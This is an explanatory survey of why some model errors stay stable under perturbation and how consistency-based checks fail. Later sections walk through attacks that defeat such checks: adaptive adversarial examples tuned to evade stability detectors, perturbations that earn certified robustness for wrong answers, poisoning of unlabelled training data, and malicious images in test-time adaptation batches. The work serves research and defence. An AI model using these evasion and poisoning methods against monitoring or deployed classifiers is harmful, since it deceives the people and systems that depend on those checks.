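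Where no tool can check the answers, labeling a few well-chosen questions may be enough to prevent collapse. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, labeling 20% of the problems worked when the researchers selected them deliberately, but not when they selected them at random. Lock-in may explain the difference, since a label adds little where the majority is already right but can change the outcome where a wrong answer is about to win.

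## Why some wrong answers survive every perturbation

A stable error is a wrong prediction that stays the same under every perturbation tried, so measuring agreement can't detect it. Majority voting can lock a model into such errors, and they limit every other use of stability too. The earlier theory describes them as mistakes without enough correctly classified neighbours, but it doesn't explain where they come from. They have several causes, with different remedies.

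### False beliefs and faulty methods

Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will name the wrong capital however you word the question. A language model that has learned a false fact or a wrong formula can behave the same way.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, looked for such errors in finance. They tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the chartered financial analyst exam, a market technician exam, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. Each of their 23,170 observations covers the answers to one question and its variants under one kind of alteration. They called an observation consistent if its score, 1 − H/log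 n, was at least 0.8, where H is the entropy of the n answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but 60% of the errors remain. Consistency is still useful, because about 90% of all answers were consistent, and 90% of the errors would have remained if consistency were unrelated to accuracy. A third of the inconsistent answers were wrong, so they are a good place for a reviewer to start. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to a perfect score of 1 hardly helped, reducing consistent errors only from 5.24% to 5.05% of all observations.

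Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, all the variants got the same wrong answer. They treat this as the main evidence that the errors are fixed preferences and not noise, but the figure probably reflects the mix of question formats. A multiple-choice question can pass the threshold only if all four answers agree, because a single different answer lowers the score to 0.59. The 77.7% corresponds to 942 errors, which is exactly the number of consistent errors from the three multiple-choice exams. The other 271 came from FinQA, where the model writes out a number. It seems that every multiple-choice error counted as identical and no FinQA error did, perhaps because the comparison treated differently written numbers as different answers.

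The 23,170 observations are also not independent. They come from 800 questions, about 29 observations each, and a model that gets a question wrong under one alteration will often get it wrong under others. If the observations were independent, the 5.8% error rate would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. In the extreme case where all observations of a question are right or wrong together, the margin is about 1.7 points.

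Errors also persist when a model answers the same question repeatedly. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

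A detector based on how much the sampled answers vary in meaning had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. It can do worse than chance because right answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent errors by definition don't. Tan and colleagues did better with a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations and was trained on labelled answers. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.75 and 0.86, and adding the activations of a second language model raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93.

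High agreement can be a particularly poor guide to correctness on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models using their own prompts. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's 50 samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested the question, so the errors often survived a change of prompt. However, an average of only 2.5 students tested each question.

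### Do different models share these errors?

If two models make different stable errors, comparing them can expose mistakes that neither model's own consistency reveals. Zhang and colleagues argue that this won't work because models fail on the same questions. In 4,264 observations shared by GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers found 159 errors that both models made consistently, 3.5 times the 44.92 they expected if the models were independent.

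The expected count includes shared errors of any kind, but the 159 include only those on which both models were consistent. Counting all shared errors gives 282, or 6.3 times the expected count, so the published ratio understates the overlap. But the calculation assumes that every question is equally hard. If some questions are difficult for any model, two models will share many errors without sharing a false belief.

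A better test is whether models that are both wrong choose the same wrong option. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions:

| Compared with gpt-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The chance figures account for each model's tendency to choose some letters more often than others. The first two differences are statistically significant, but the third is not (p = 0.07). Because there were so few questions, these results are only preliminary evidence that companies' models share particular mistakes.

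Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their definition is stricter, and short factual questions allow more varied wrong answers than multiple-choice questions with four options. Checking answers against a second model is therefore worth trying, but agreement between the models doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

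Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Ding found a question where the official answer was B but all four models answered D. Faulty keys would produce this pattern of stable, shared errors, so both the 48% error rate and the overlap between models may be somewhat too high.

### Skewed class frequencies

A classifier learns what each class looks like and how common it is in the training data. If normal scans were six times as common as diseased ones in training, the classifier will tend to classify an unclear scan as normal. This bias affects every perturbed copy, so a stability loss can't detect it.

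Kalita and Singh found a clear case among retinal scans. Their four convolutional networks with frozen features were only 62% to 65% accurate, yet they kept the same answer on 91% to 93% of the altered copies. One of the six alterations, a two-degree rotation, left the tiny images unchanged. Without it, the networks still kept their answers on about 90% to 92% of the copies.

In the training data, 47.2% of scans were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of all four classes. A ResNet-18 with frozen features correctly classified 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for drusen were as stable as its other answers.

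If the class frequencies in the new data are known, there is a simple correction. For each class, it adds

log(frequency in the new data) − log(frequency in training)

to the logit. This is the same as multiplying each probability by the ratio of the two frequencies and rescaling. Suppose a network gives a scan a probability of 0.70 for normal and 0.30 for drusen. Multiplying by 0.25/0.472 and 0.25/0.08 gives 0.37 and 0.94, which rescale to 0.28 and 0.72. The answer changes from normal to drusen.

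Across 33 training runs, this correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. Kalita and Singh also measured accuracy minus the average consistency score, which becomes strongly negative when many wrong predictions are stable. The correction narrowed this gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. When they estimated the new frequencies from unlabelled scans instead, the gap narrowed only to −0.224.

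Another possible explanation was that features learned from everyday photographs don't suit retinal scans. To test this, Kalita and Singh trained a network on retinal scans alone. When its accuracy during training was about the same as the frozen ResNet-18's, its gap was −0.331, compared with −0.308 for the frozen network. Unsuitable features therefore can't be the whole explanation, and about 60% of the gap remains unexplained.

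They also produced the same effect deliberately. They took CIFAR-10, where the gap is normally small, removed most of the training images of birds and cats, and tested on equal numbers of all ten classes:

| Bird and cat images kept | Accuracy | Birds and cats recognised | Stability on birds and cats | Gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% | 87% | −0.060 | −0.060 |
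| 10% | 82.1% | 48% | 81% | −0.101 | −0.070 |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% | 82% | −0.175 | −0.083 |

In the last row, the network misclassified 91% of the birds and cats but kept its answer on 82% of their altered copies. Accuracy on these classes fell sharply, while stability barely changed. Because only the number of training images differed between the rows, this is strong evidence that skewed frequencies can cause stable errors. The correction removed most of the added gap, so these errors are easier to repair than false beliefs, as long as someone knows the new frequencies.

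### A misleading feature in every copy

A classifier that relies on the background, as in the Waterbirds example, may label a land bird beside a lake as a waterbird. Rotating, blurring or brightening the photograph leaves the lake in place, so every copy gets the same wrong answer.

A stability loss can encourage a classifier to rely on a photograph's background instead of its subject. Suppose one bird classifier uses the bird's shape and another uses the background, and each is wrong on 5% of the training photographs. If blurring changes 3% of the first classifier's answers and none of the second's, the loss favours the second.

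In multiple-choice questions, the misleading feature can be the position of an option. Sampling the same question 50 times never changes the order of the options, so a preference for certain letters can look like confidence in an answer. Ding randomly reordered the options of 48 GPQA questions twice. The majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with the smaller gpt-4.1-mini. Both before and after the reordering, the two models chose D only about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased choice.

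Reordering the options exposes only errors that depend on position. In the finance study, the models made 136 consistent errors on the reordering test, giving the same wrong answer wherever it appeared.

A model that describes images may rely on which words usually go together. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) presents ten cases in which rewording the text without changing its meaning corrected such an error. One photograph shows a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman holds up to her face. The original caption's wording alone made "nose" 99.8% likely as the missing word, and the model answered "nose". A different wording reduced this to 14.8%, and the model answered "face". Altering the photograph probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the misleading cue was in the text. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

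The remedy is to perturb the suspected feature itself, for example by replacing the background or reordering the options. This works only for features that someone already suspects.

### Too much invariance

The causes so far produce wrong answers to inputs whose right answer stays fixed. A model can also go wrong by keeping its answer when a change to the input alters the right one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed how severe this failure can be in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that turns a photograph into a list of numbers from which the photograph can be reconstructed exactly. The classifier uses 1,000 of these numbers as the logits for the ImageNet classes and ignores the rest.

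"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" combined the 1,000 logits from one photograph with another photograph's remaining outputs, which the classifier ignores, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard network. A search also found such images for an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

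Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss. A network can minimize it by using enough information to predict the labels, without using everything that distinguishes the classes. If texture is enough to tell cats from dogs in the training data, the network doesn't need to use shape. These images are artificial, however, and the experiment doesn't show how often the same weakness causes errors on natural photographs.

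Training for stability can make the problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the test digits, it provably gives the correct original label after any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They looked for changes within this limit that turn one digit into another in people's eyes:

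1. Take a test digit, such as a 3.
2. Search the training images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the one closest to it.
3. Move the pixels of the 3 towards that image, by at most 0.4 each.
4. Ask people which digit they now see.

For 37 of 100 images, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The classifier kept the original label on 96 of the 100, as the guarantee would suggest, but matched the people's labels on only 63. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and the classifier matched people on only 12% of those. The proof is correct, but the range over which it guarantees stability includes images whose correct label has changed.

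An undefended network did better than every defended one. On images that people now labelled differently, it agreed with them 51% of the time, compared with 8% for one of the defended classifiers. Training with rotated and shifted digits reduced the excess invariance, but networks trained to resist large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test digits, and Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain why. One input value, x₁, defines the class: it is 0.5 for the first class and −0.5 for the second. Another value, x₂, is 1 or −1 and usually matches the class in a tidy dataset, but is barely correlated with it in the wider world. If the allowed perturbations change each value by up to 0.99, they can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A stable classifier therefore has to ignore x₁, even though it defines the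 class. With one choice of settings, relying on x₂ gives about 95% accuracy on the tidy dataset and 50.5% elsewhere.

Real digits have similar features. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, even though an 8 can be drawn with thick or thin strokes. Virtual adversarial training also requires stability throughout a fixed radius, so too large a radius could have the same effect.

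No simple choice of radius solves this. Two changes to a photograph can have the same mathematical size even though one is faint noise and the other replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. Finding a measure of distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because with such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything else.

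Models that answer questions about images can fail in a related way when they rely on what is usually true. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five leading models of early 2025 on familiar subjects, such as animals, flags and logos. All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. When the images were altered so that the familiar answer was wrong, the models' average accuracy fell to 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the familiar one. Newer models may well do better, but the test remains useful because it changes the right answer and checks whether the model's answer changes too.

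### A consistent feature that isn't the one sought

Sometimes a method finds a perfectly consistent classification of the wrong thing. Contrast-consistent search, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to find out which statements a language model represents as true without using any labels. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", it makes one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss for each question is

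[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for contradictory statements. The second discourages the probe from giving both a probability of one half. This is a kind of stability loss, except that the right answer reverses between the two copies.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that minimizing the loss doesn't necessarily find truth. Suppose h is any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero for every question. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and all of them have zero loss. This ambiguity is much worse than swapped class names, which leave the groups intact.

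The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a simple probe may be unable to represent most of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The label-free methods had separated positive from negative reviews well, but adding these words reduced their accuracy to 50%. Many of the probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

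In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed that she always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search then reproduced her wrong answers about companies, although probes from the other label-free methods mostly didn't.

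The consistency requirement may contribute little even when the method works. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores logical consistency, made similar predictions. Both methods seem to pick up the most prominent feature, which is only sometimes whether a statement is true.

Burns has argued that few features of a model behave like truth, so researchers could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a language model must represent what many people and groups believe in order to predict their writing, and each set of beliefs can be logically consistent. No one has yet established how long such a list would be.

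In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on less artificial data. Most methods classified political statements by political leaning, even though the researchers asked for factual accuracy. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution also made the methods less accurate. Combining several label-free predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only partly. No method was reliable when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth, or when most of the answers in the training data were correct.

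### Labelling a sample of the stable predictions

All these errors look like correct answers to a consistency test, but a person who knows the right answers can count them. Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. The procedure is short:

1. Collect the predictions that stayed the same under the chosen perturbations.
2. Draw a random sample of them.
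3. Have someone find the right answer for each input without seeing the model's prediction.
4. Count the errors and calculate an interval for the error rate among all the stable predictions.

Suppose a sample of 200 contains 12 errors, a rate of 6%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, contains every true rate r that is compatible with this result:

|0.06 − r| ≤ 1.96 · √(r(1 − r)/200)

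The right-hand side is 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Solving for r gives a range from 3.5% to 10.2%. If 9,000 predictions were stable, about 310 to 920 of them are probably wrong.

The estimate from 200 labels is precise enough for a user who can accept an error rate of up to 15%, but not for one who needs a rate below 5%, because the interval includes values on both sides of 5%. If the observed rate stayed at 6%, showing that the true rate is above 5% would take about 2,000 labels.

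The interval assumes independent draws, so the sample should contain different questions rather than several rewordings of the same one. A second language model is a poor substitute for the person in step 3 if it may share the first model's mistakes. The result applies only to data from the same source, and a change in class frequencies can make it out of date.

An overall rate can hide a serious problem in a rare class. If 8% of the stable predictions are for scans with drusen, a sample of 200 will contain about 16 such scans, too few for a precise estimate. Nobody can pick out more of them in advance, because the true class is unknown until someone labels the scan. Drawing extra scans from those the model classifies as drusen would miss the drusen scans it misclassifies. It is more useful to label extra scans from those predicted "normal", where most of the missed cases are likely to be.

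## Attacks that make wrong answers stable

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. If a defence trusts only stable predictions, the attacker needs a wrong answer that stays the same when the defence blurs, rotates or otherwise perturbs the input. The optimisation methods that find wrong answers can also search for wrong answers that are stable. An attacker can instead tamper with the unlabelled data that a model learns from. The experiments below all use images, although jailbreaks raise similar problems for language models.

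### Detecting attacks by their instability

An adversarial alteration is usually tuned to one exact image, so a harmless change to that image may undo it. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) built a detector on this idea. The detector makes two copies of an image, one with fewer colours and one smoothed by a filter, and compares the model's class probabilities on the copies with those on the original. It flags the image if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. Against eleven existing attacks, it caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while flagging about 5% of clean images.

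Even at these rates, most alarms would be false where attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 images are adversarial, a detector with the CIFAR-10 rates catches eight or nine of them and raises about 500 false alarms.

None of the eleven attacks took the detector into account, and Xu and colleagues left attacks that do, called adaptive attacks, to future work. He, Wei and colleagues soon tried one in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). They took 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the model already misclassified, and searched for altered versions that were misclassified but stayed below the detector's threshold. They found one for every remaining image. On CIFAR-10, predictions differed by an average of 0.168 for the attacked images and 0.225 for the clean ones, so the attacked images looked more stable.

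Attackers did have to make larger changes to get past the detector. On CIFAR-10, the average size of the changes (the square root of the summed squared changes) rose from 0.214 to 0.601. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, 0.601 changes each value by about 1% of the full range. On MNIST the figure was about 17%, which is much easier to notice.

Feature squeezing was one of many defences that researchers defeated. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten detection methods, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) got past feature squeezing's combined detector by running existing attacks at higher strength. Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published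 defences whose inventors had already run such tests. They concluded that no single attack strategy works against every defence, so researchers have to design a fair test for each one.

### Consistency against an unaware attacker

Kalita and Singh returned to the idea in 2026 with a consistency score that combines label stability and changes in confidence over six mild perturbations. Before running the experiment, they recorded their prediction that the score would be useful here because an attack distorts the original logits.

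They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, a standard method that changes the pixels in small steps to increase the model's loss. A budget of 2/255 means that no pixel value may move by more than 2 of its 255 levels. The table shows the AUROC for separating clean images from attacked ones, where a lower score should indicate an attack:

| Score | Budget 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
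|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Closeness to the training data's features | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Stability of the network's internal features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Consistency beat confidence in all 42 runs at every budget. Confidence did worse than chance because the attack made the networks more confident in the wrong class than they normally are in the right one. The consistency score became less useful as the budget grew, probably because a stronger attack moves the image too far into the wrong class for mild perturbations to bring it back. The best score in the table also measures stability, but of the features just before the network's final layer rather than of its answers.

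The confidence figures show how little a test proves when the attacker is unaware of the detector. An AUROC of 0.023 means attacked images almost always had higher confidence than clean ones. Flagging unusually high confidence would therefore have given an AUROC of 0.977 at the largest budget, better than any score in the table. But an attacker who knew about this detector could probably avoid it by stopping as soon as the wrong class was modestly ahead.

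### An attacker who knows about the score

Kalita and Singh then gave the attack a second goal. As well as pushing the prediction away from the true class, it penalised any change in the new prediction under the six perturbations. They tested three weights for this stability term on four of the networks:

| Weight on stability | 4/255: attacks that succeed | 4/255: detection AUROC | 8/255: attacks that succeed | 8/255: detection AUROC |
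|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

With the moderate weight at 8/255, most attacks still worked and detection was poor. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.67 would mean catching only about 15% of attacked images at a 5% false alarm rate. With the strong weight, attacked images became more stable than clean ones, but few were still misclassified.

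The detection figures in the last row cover all attacked images, including the large majority on which the attack failed. Those images kept their original answer and became more stable. An attacker needs the misclassified images to escape detection, but the table doesn't report these separately. The overall AUROC is an average over attacked images, so at 8/255, even if the failed attacks contributed nothing to it, the successful 9% could have had an AUROC of at most about 0.05/0.09, or 0.56, and most detectors would miss them. At 4/255, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

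The results therefore show that this attack had difficulty making these networks' predictions both wrong and stable. Among attacked images, the consistency score still separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 at every weight. The results do not show that the two goals conflict in general, because the attack used only one objective, 20 steps and no weight between 1 and 5. Kalita and Singh do not claim that the score protects a model. The thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had also passed their inventors' own adaptive tests.

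At a success rate of 9%, an attacker who must alter one particular photograph will usually fail, but one who can use any of 25 photographs has a 91% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

### Randomised smoothing

The repeated failure of detectors led researchers to look for guarantees that hold against every attack of limited size. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

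1. Make many copies of the image x and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy with f.
3. Return the most common class as g's answer.

Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within the distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

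of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and distance is again the square root of the summed squared changes. R is called the certified radius. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies are classified as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this allows one value to change by 0.64, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.012 each.

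The proof for two classes considers the worst classifier compatible with these percentages. Altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that call 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses "cat" fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After the move, its share of "cat" is

Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/0.5)

For an alteration of size 0.30, this is still 0.75. It reaches 0.50 at a size of 0.64, so no smaller alteration can change g's answer, whatever f is. That radius can't be increased without more information about f, because with the worst-case f, g's answer changes just beyond it.

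Smoothing gives a stronger guarantee than the margin certificate described earlier. It covers every alteration within the radius, whereas the margin certificate covered six chosen perturbations and held only on average over images from one source. p_A has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, so the smoothing certificate holds only with high probability. If 1,000 copies all get the same class, p_A is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.23.

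The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of clean images, and on 49% it was both right and certified to a radius of at least 0.5. To certify a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues had to raise σ to 1. The classifier was then right on 44% of clean images, and both right and certified to that radius on 12%.

Producing one certificate takes many passes through the network. *RRISE* (2026) reduces this computation by training a second network to predict the smoothed class probabilities directly. A calibration step then turns these predictions into certified radii that hold with high probability. Such calibration guarantees normally assume that new images resemble the calibration images, but an attacker's images may not.

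### Certificates for wrong answers

The formula for R does not use the true class. If the classifier classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a cat photograph as "dog", the answer "dog" has a certified radius of 0.64, the same as "cat" had in the example. Cohen and colleagues could count only right answers in the certified accuracies above because they had labels for the test images, but a new image has no label.

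In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a classifier that ignores its input and returns one class with probability 0.75. It still gets a certificate for every image, with a radius of 0.34 when there are two classes and σ = 0.5. They argue that researchers should describe a certificate as the distance within which the class cannot change, rather than the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the image has already been attacked, the certificate applies to the attacker's answer, and no change within that distance can reverse it.

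In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) produced such images deliberately. Their attack searches for an alteration that makes the noisy copies agree on a wrong class. The alteration can be larger than the certified radius and still look natural because it is smooth and barely changes the colour balance. In one example, a smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate. The less restricted version of the attack found a misclassified image for every test image on which the classifier gave an answer.

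The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked images:

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, a user who trusted only images with large certified radii would favour the attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked images had larger radii on average in every setting, but by their own figures this is not true for ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

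Attacks also produced certified wrong answers on CIFAR-10 networks that used a method other than smoothing, which computes certificates by tracking the largest possible effect of pixel changes through each layer. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, about 33% of attacked images were misclassified but certified, while 28% to 29% of unaltered images were correctly classified and certified.

All these certificates are mathematically correct. The attacked image is surrounded by images with the same label, and the original photograph lies outside that region. A certificate is useful when the starting image is known to be clean and correctly classified, because it then limits what an attacker can do to that image. It doesn't show that an image from an unknown source is clean or correctly classified.

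Publishing certificates can help an attacker, because they show where adversarial examples cannot be and so narrow the search. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues describe an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest adversarial alterations 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median alteration size by more than 10%. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

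### Poisoned training images

An attacker can create stable errors during semi-supervised training. The unlabelled images often come from the internet, where anyone can upload them, and nobody checks them closely because that would take almost as much work as labelling them. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) tested whether adding a few images could make the trained model give a chosen wrong answer for one chosen picture.

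The attack exploits the way labels spread between similar images. The attacker adds the chosen image to the unlabelled data, along with a series of intermediate images between it and a labelled example of the wrong class. In the graph view, these images connect two groups that should be separate. During training, the model gave the wrong pseudo-label first to the images nearest the labelled example, then to the next ones, and finally to the chosen image. Because that image is part of the unlabelled data, the stability loss then trains the model to repeat the mistake on altered copies of it.

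Carlini ran the attack eight times for each of eight combinations of method and dataset, using FixMatch, UDA and an older method called MixMatch:

| Share of unlabelled images added by the attacker | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43 of 64 (67%) |
| 0.5% | 58 of 64 (91%) |

On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 images. The poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary test images as clean ones, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal the attack. Eight attempts per combination give only rough rates, and success depended heavily on the pictures. In a larger experiment with 1,600 shortened training runs, the success rate ranged from 25% when the chosen wrong class was "horse" to 85% when it was "bird" or "cat".

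The main experiments assume that the attacker knows at least one labelled training image. Without that knowledge, about half the attacks succeeded when the attacker supplied 1% of the data. The other attacks also made the model misclassify the picture, but not as the intended class.

More accurate methods were easier to poison, probably because methods that learn more from unlabelled images also learn more from malicious ones. The attack rarely worked on older methods such as the Π-model, which reached only about 60% accuracy in this test. When Carlini deliberately trained the newer methods less well, they also became more resistant. Extra labels protected some methods more than others. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% poisoning, going from 40 to 4,000 labels cut successful attacks on MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but attacks on FixMatch still succeeded seven times in eight.

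Carlini proposed two defences. The first groups images by pixel similarity and removes the largest group, which contained the poisoned images. It stopped the original attack, but an attacker could adapt to its measure of similarity. The second records how the model's prediction for each unlabelled image changes during training. Many other images influence the prediction for a clean image, while the prediction for a poisoned image mainly follows those for its neighbours on the bridge. This defence separated poisoned images from clean ones perfectly in every task tested. It requires training the model twice, and Carlini expected that later attacks would defeat it too.

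### Malicious images in a test batch

An attacker does not even need access to the training data if the model uses test-time adaptation. Tent and similar methods adjust a model to each batch of test images, so one user's images can affect another user's answers. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that an attacker can use this to change the prediction for an unaltered image.

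The main weakness is the normalisation layers, which use means and variances from the current batch. Suppose one unit in the network has an average value of 0 on clean images and a value of 0.3 on the victim's image. If 10 images in a batch of 200 have a value of 10 and the rest average 0, the batch mean rises to 0.5, and the victim's value goes from above average to below it. Small shifts like this in many units can add up to a different answer.

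In the experiments, the attacker tried to make the model give one untouched image a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows the range of success rates across six adaptation methods, with 200 images per batch:

| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 20% | 83–93% | 99.9–100% | not tested |

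An attacker can also try to damage every prediction. On ImageNet-C, when 10% of the batch was malicious, the error on the other images rose from 43–48% to 70–79% for three of the methods.

These figures assume a powerful attacker who knows the model's weights and can see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. But the attack was not hard to hide. When Wu and colleagues limited changes to the malicious images to 8/255 per pixel, which is almost invisible, 32 such images in a batch of 200 still gave nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C.

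Several defences reduced the risk on ImageNet-C without removing it. Starting from a network trained to resist adversarial examples made small attacks much less effective, but 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mixing the batch statistics with those from training also helped, because an attacker can't alter the training statistics. With 60% of the weight on the training statistics and a resistant network, 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images. Using only training statistics in the last few layers reduced the risk further, but a larger number of malicious images could still succeed.

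Methods that adapt to one image at a time, such as MEMO, avoid this attack if they reset the model after each image, because no other user's image can then influence the result. However, they can't use information from the rest of the batch, and they remain vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples, in which the attacker alters the image itself so that the model misclassifies most of its copies.
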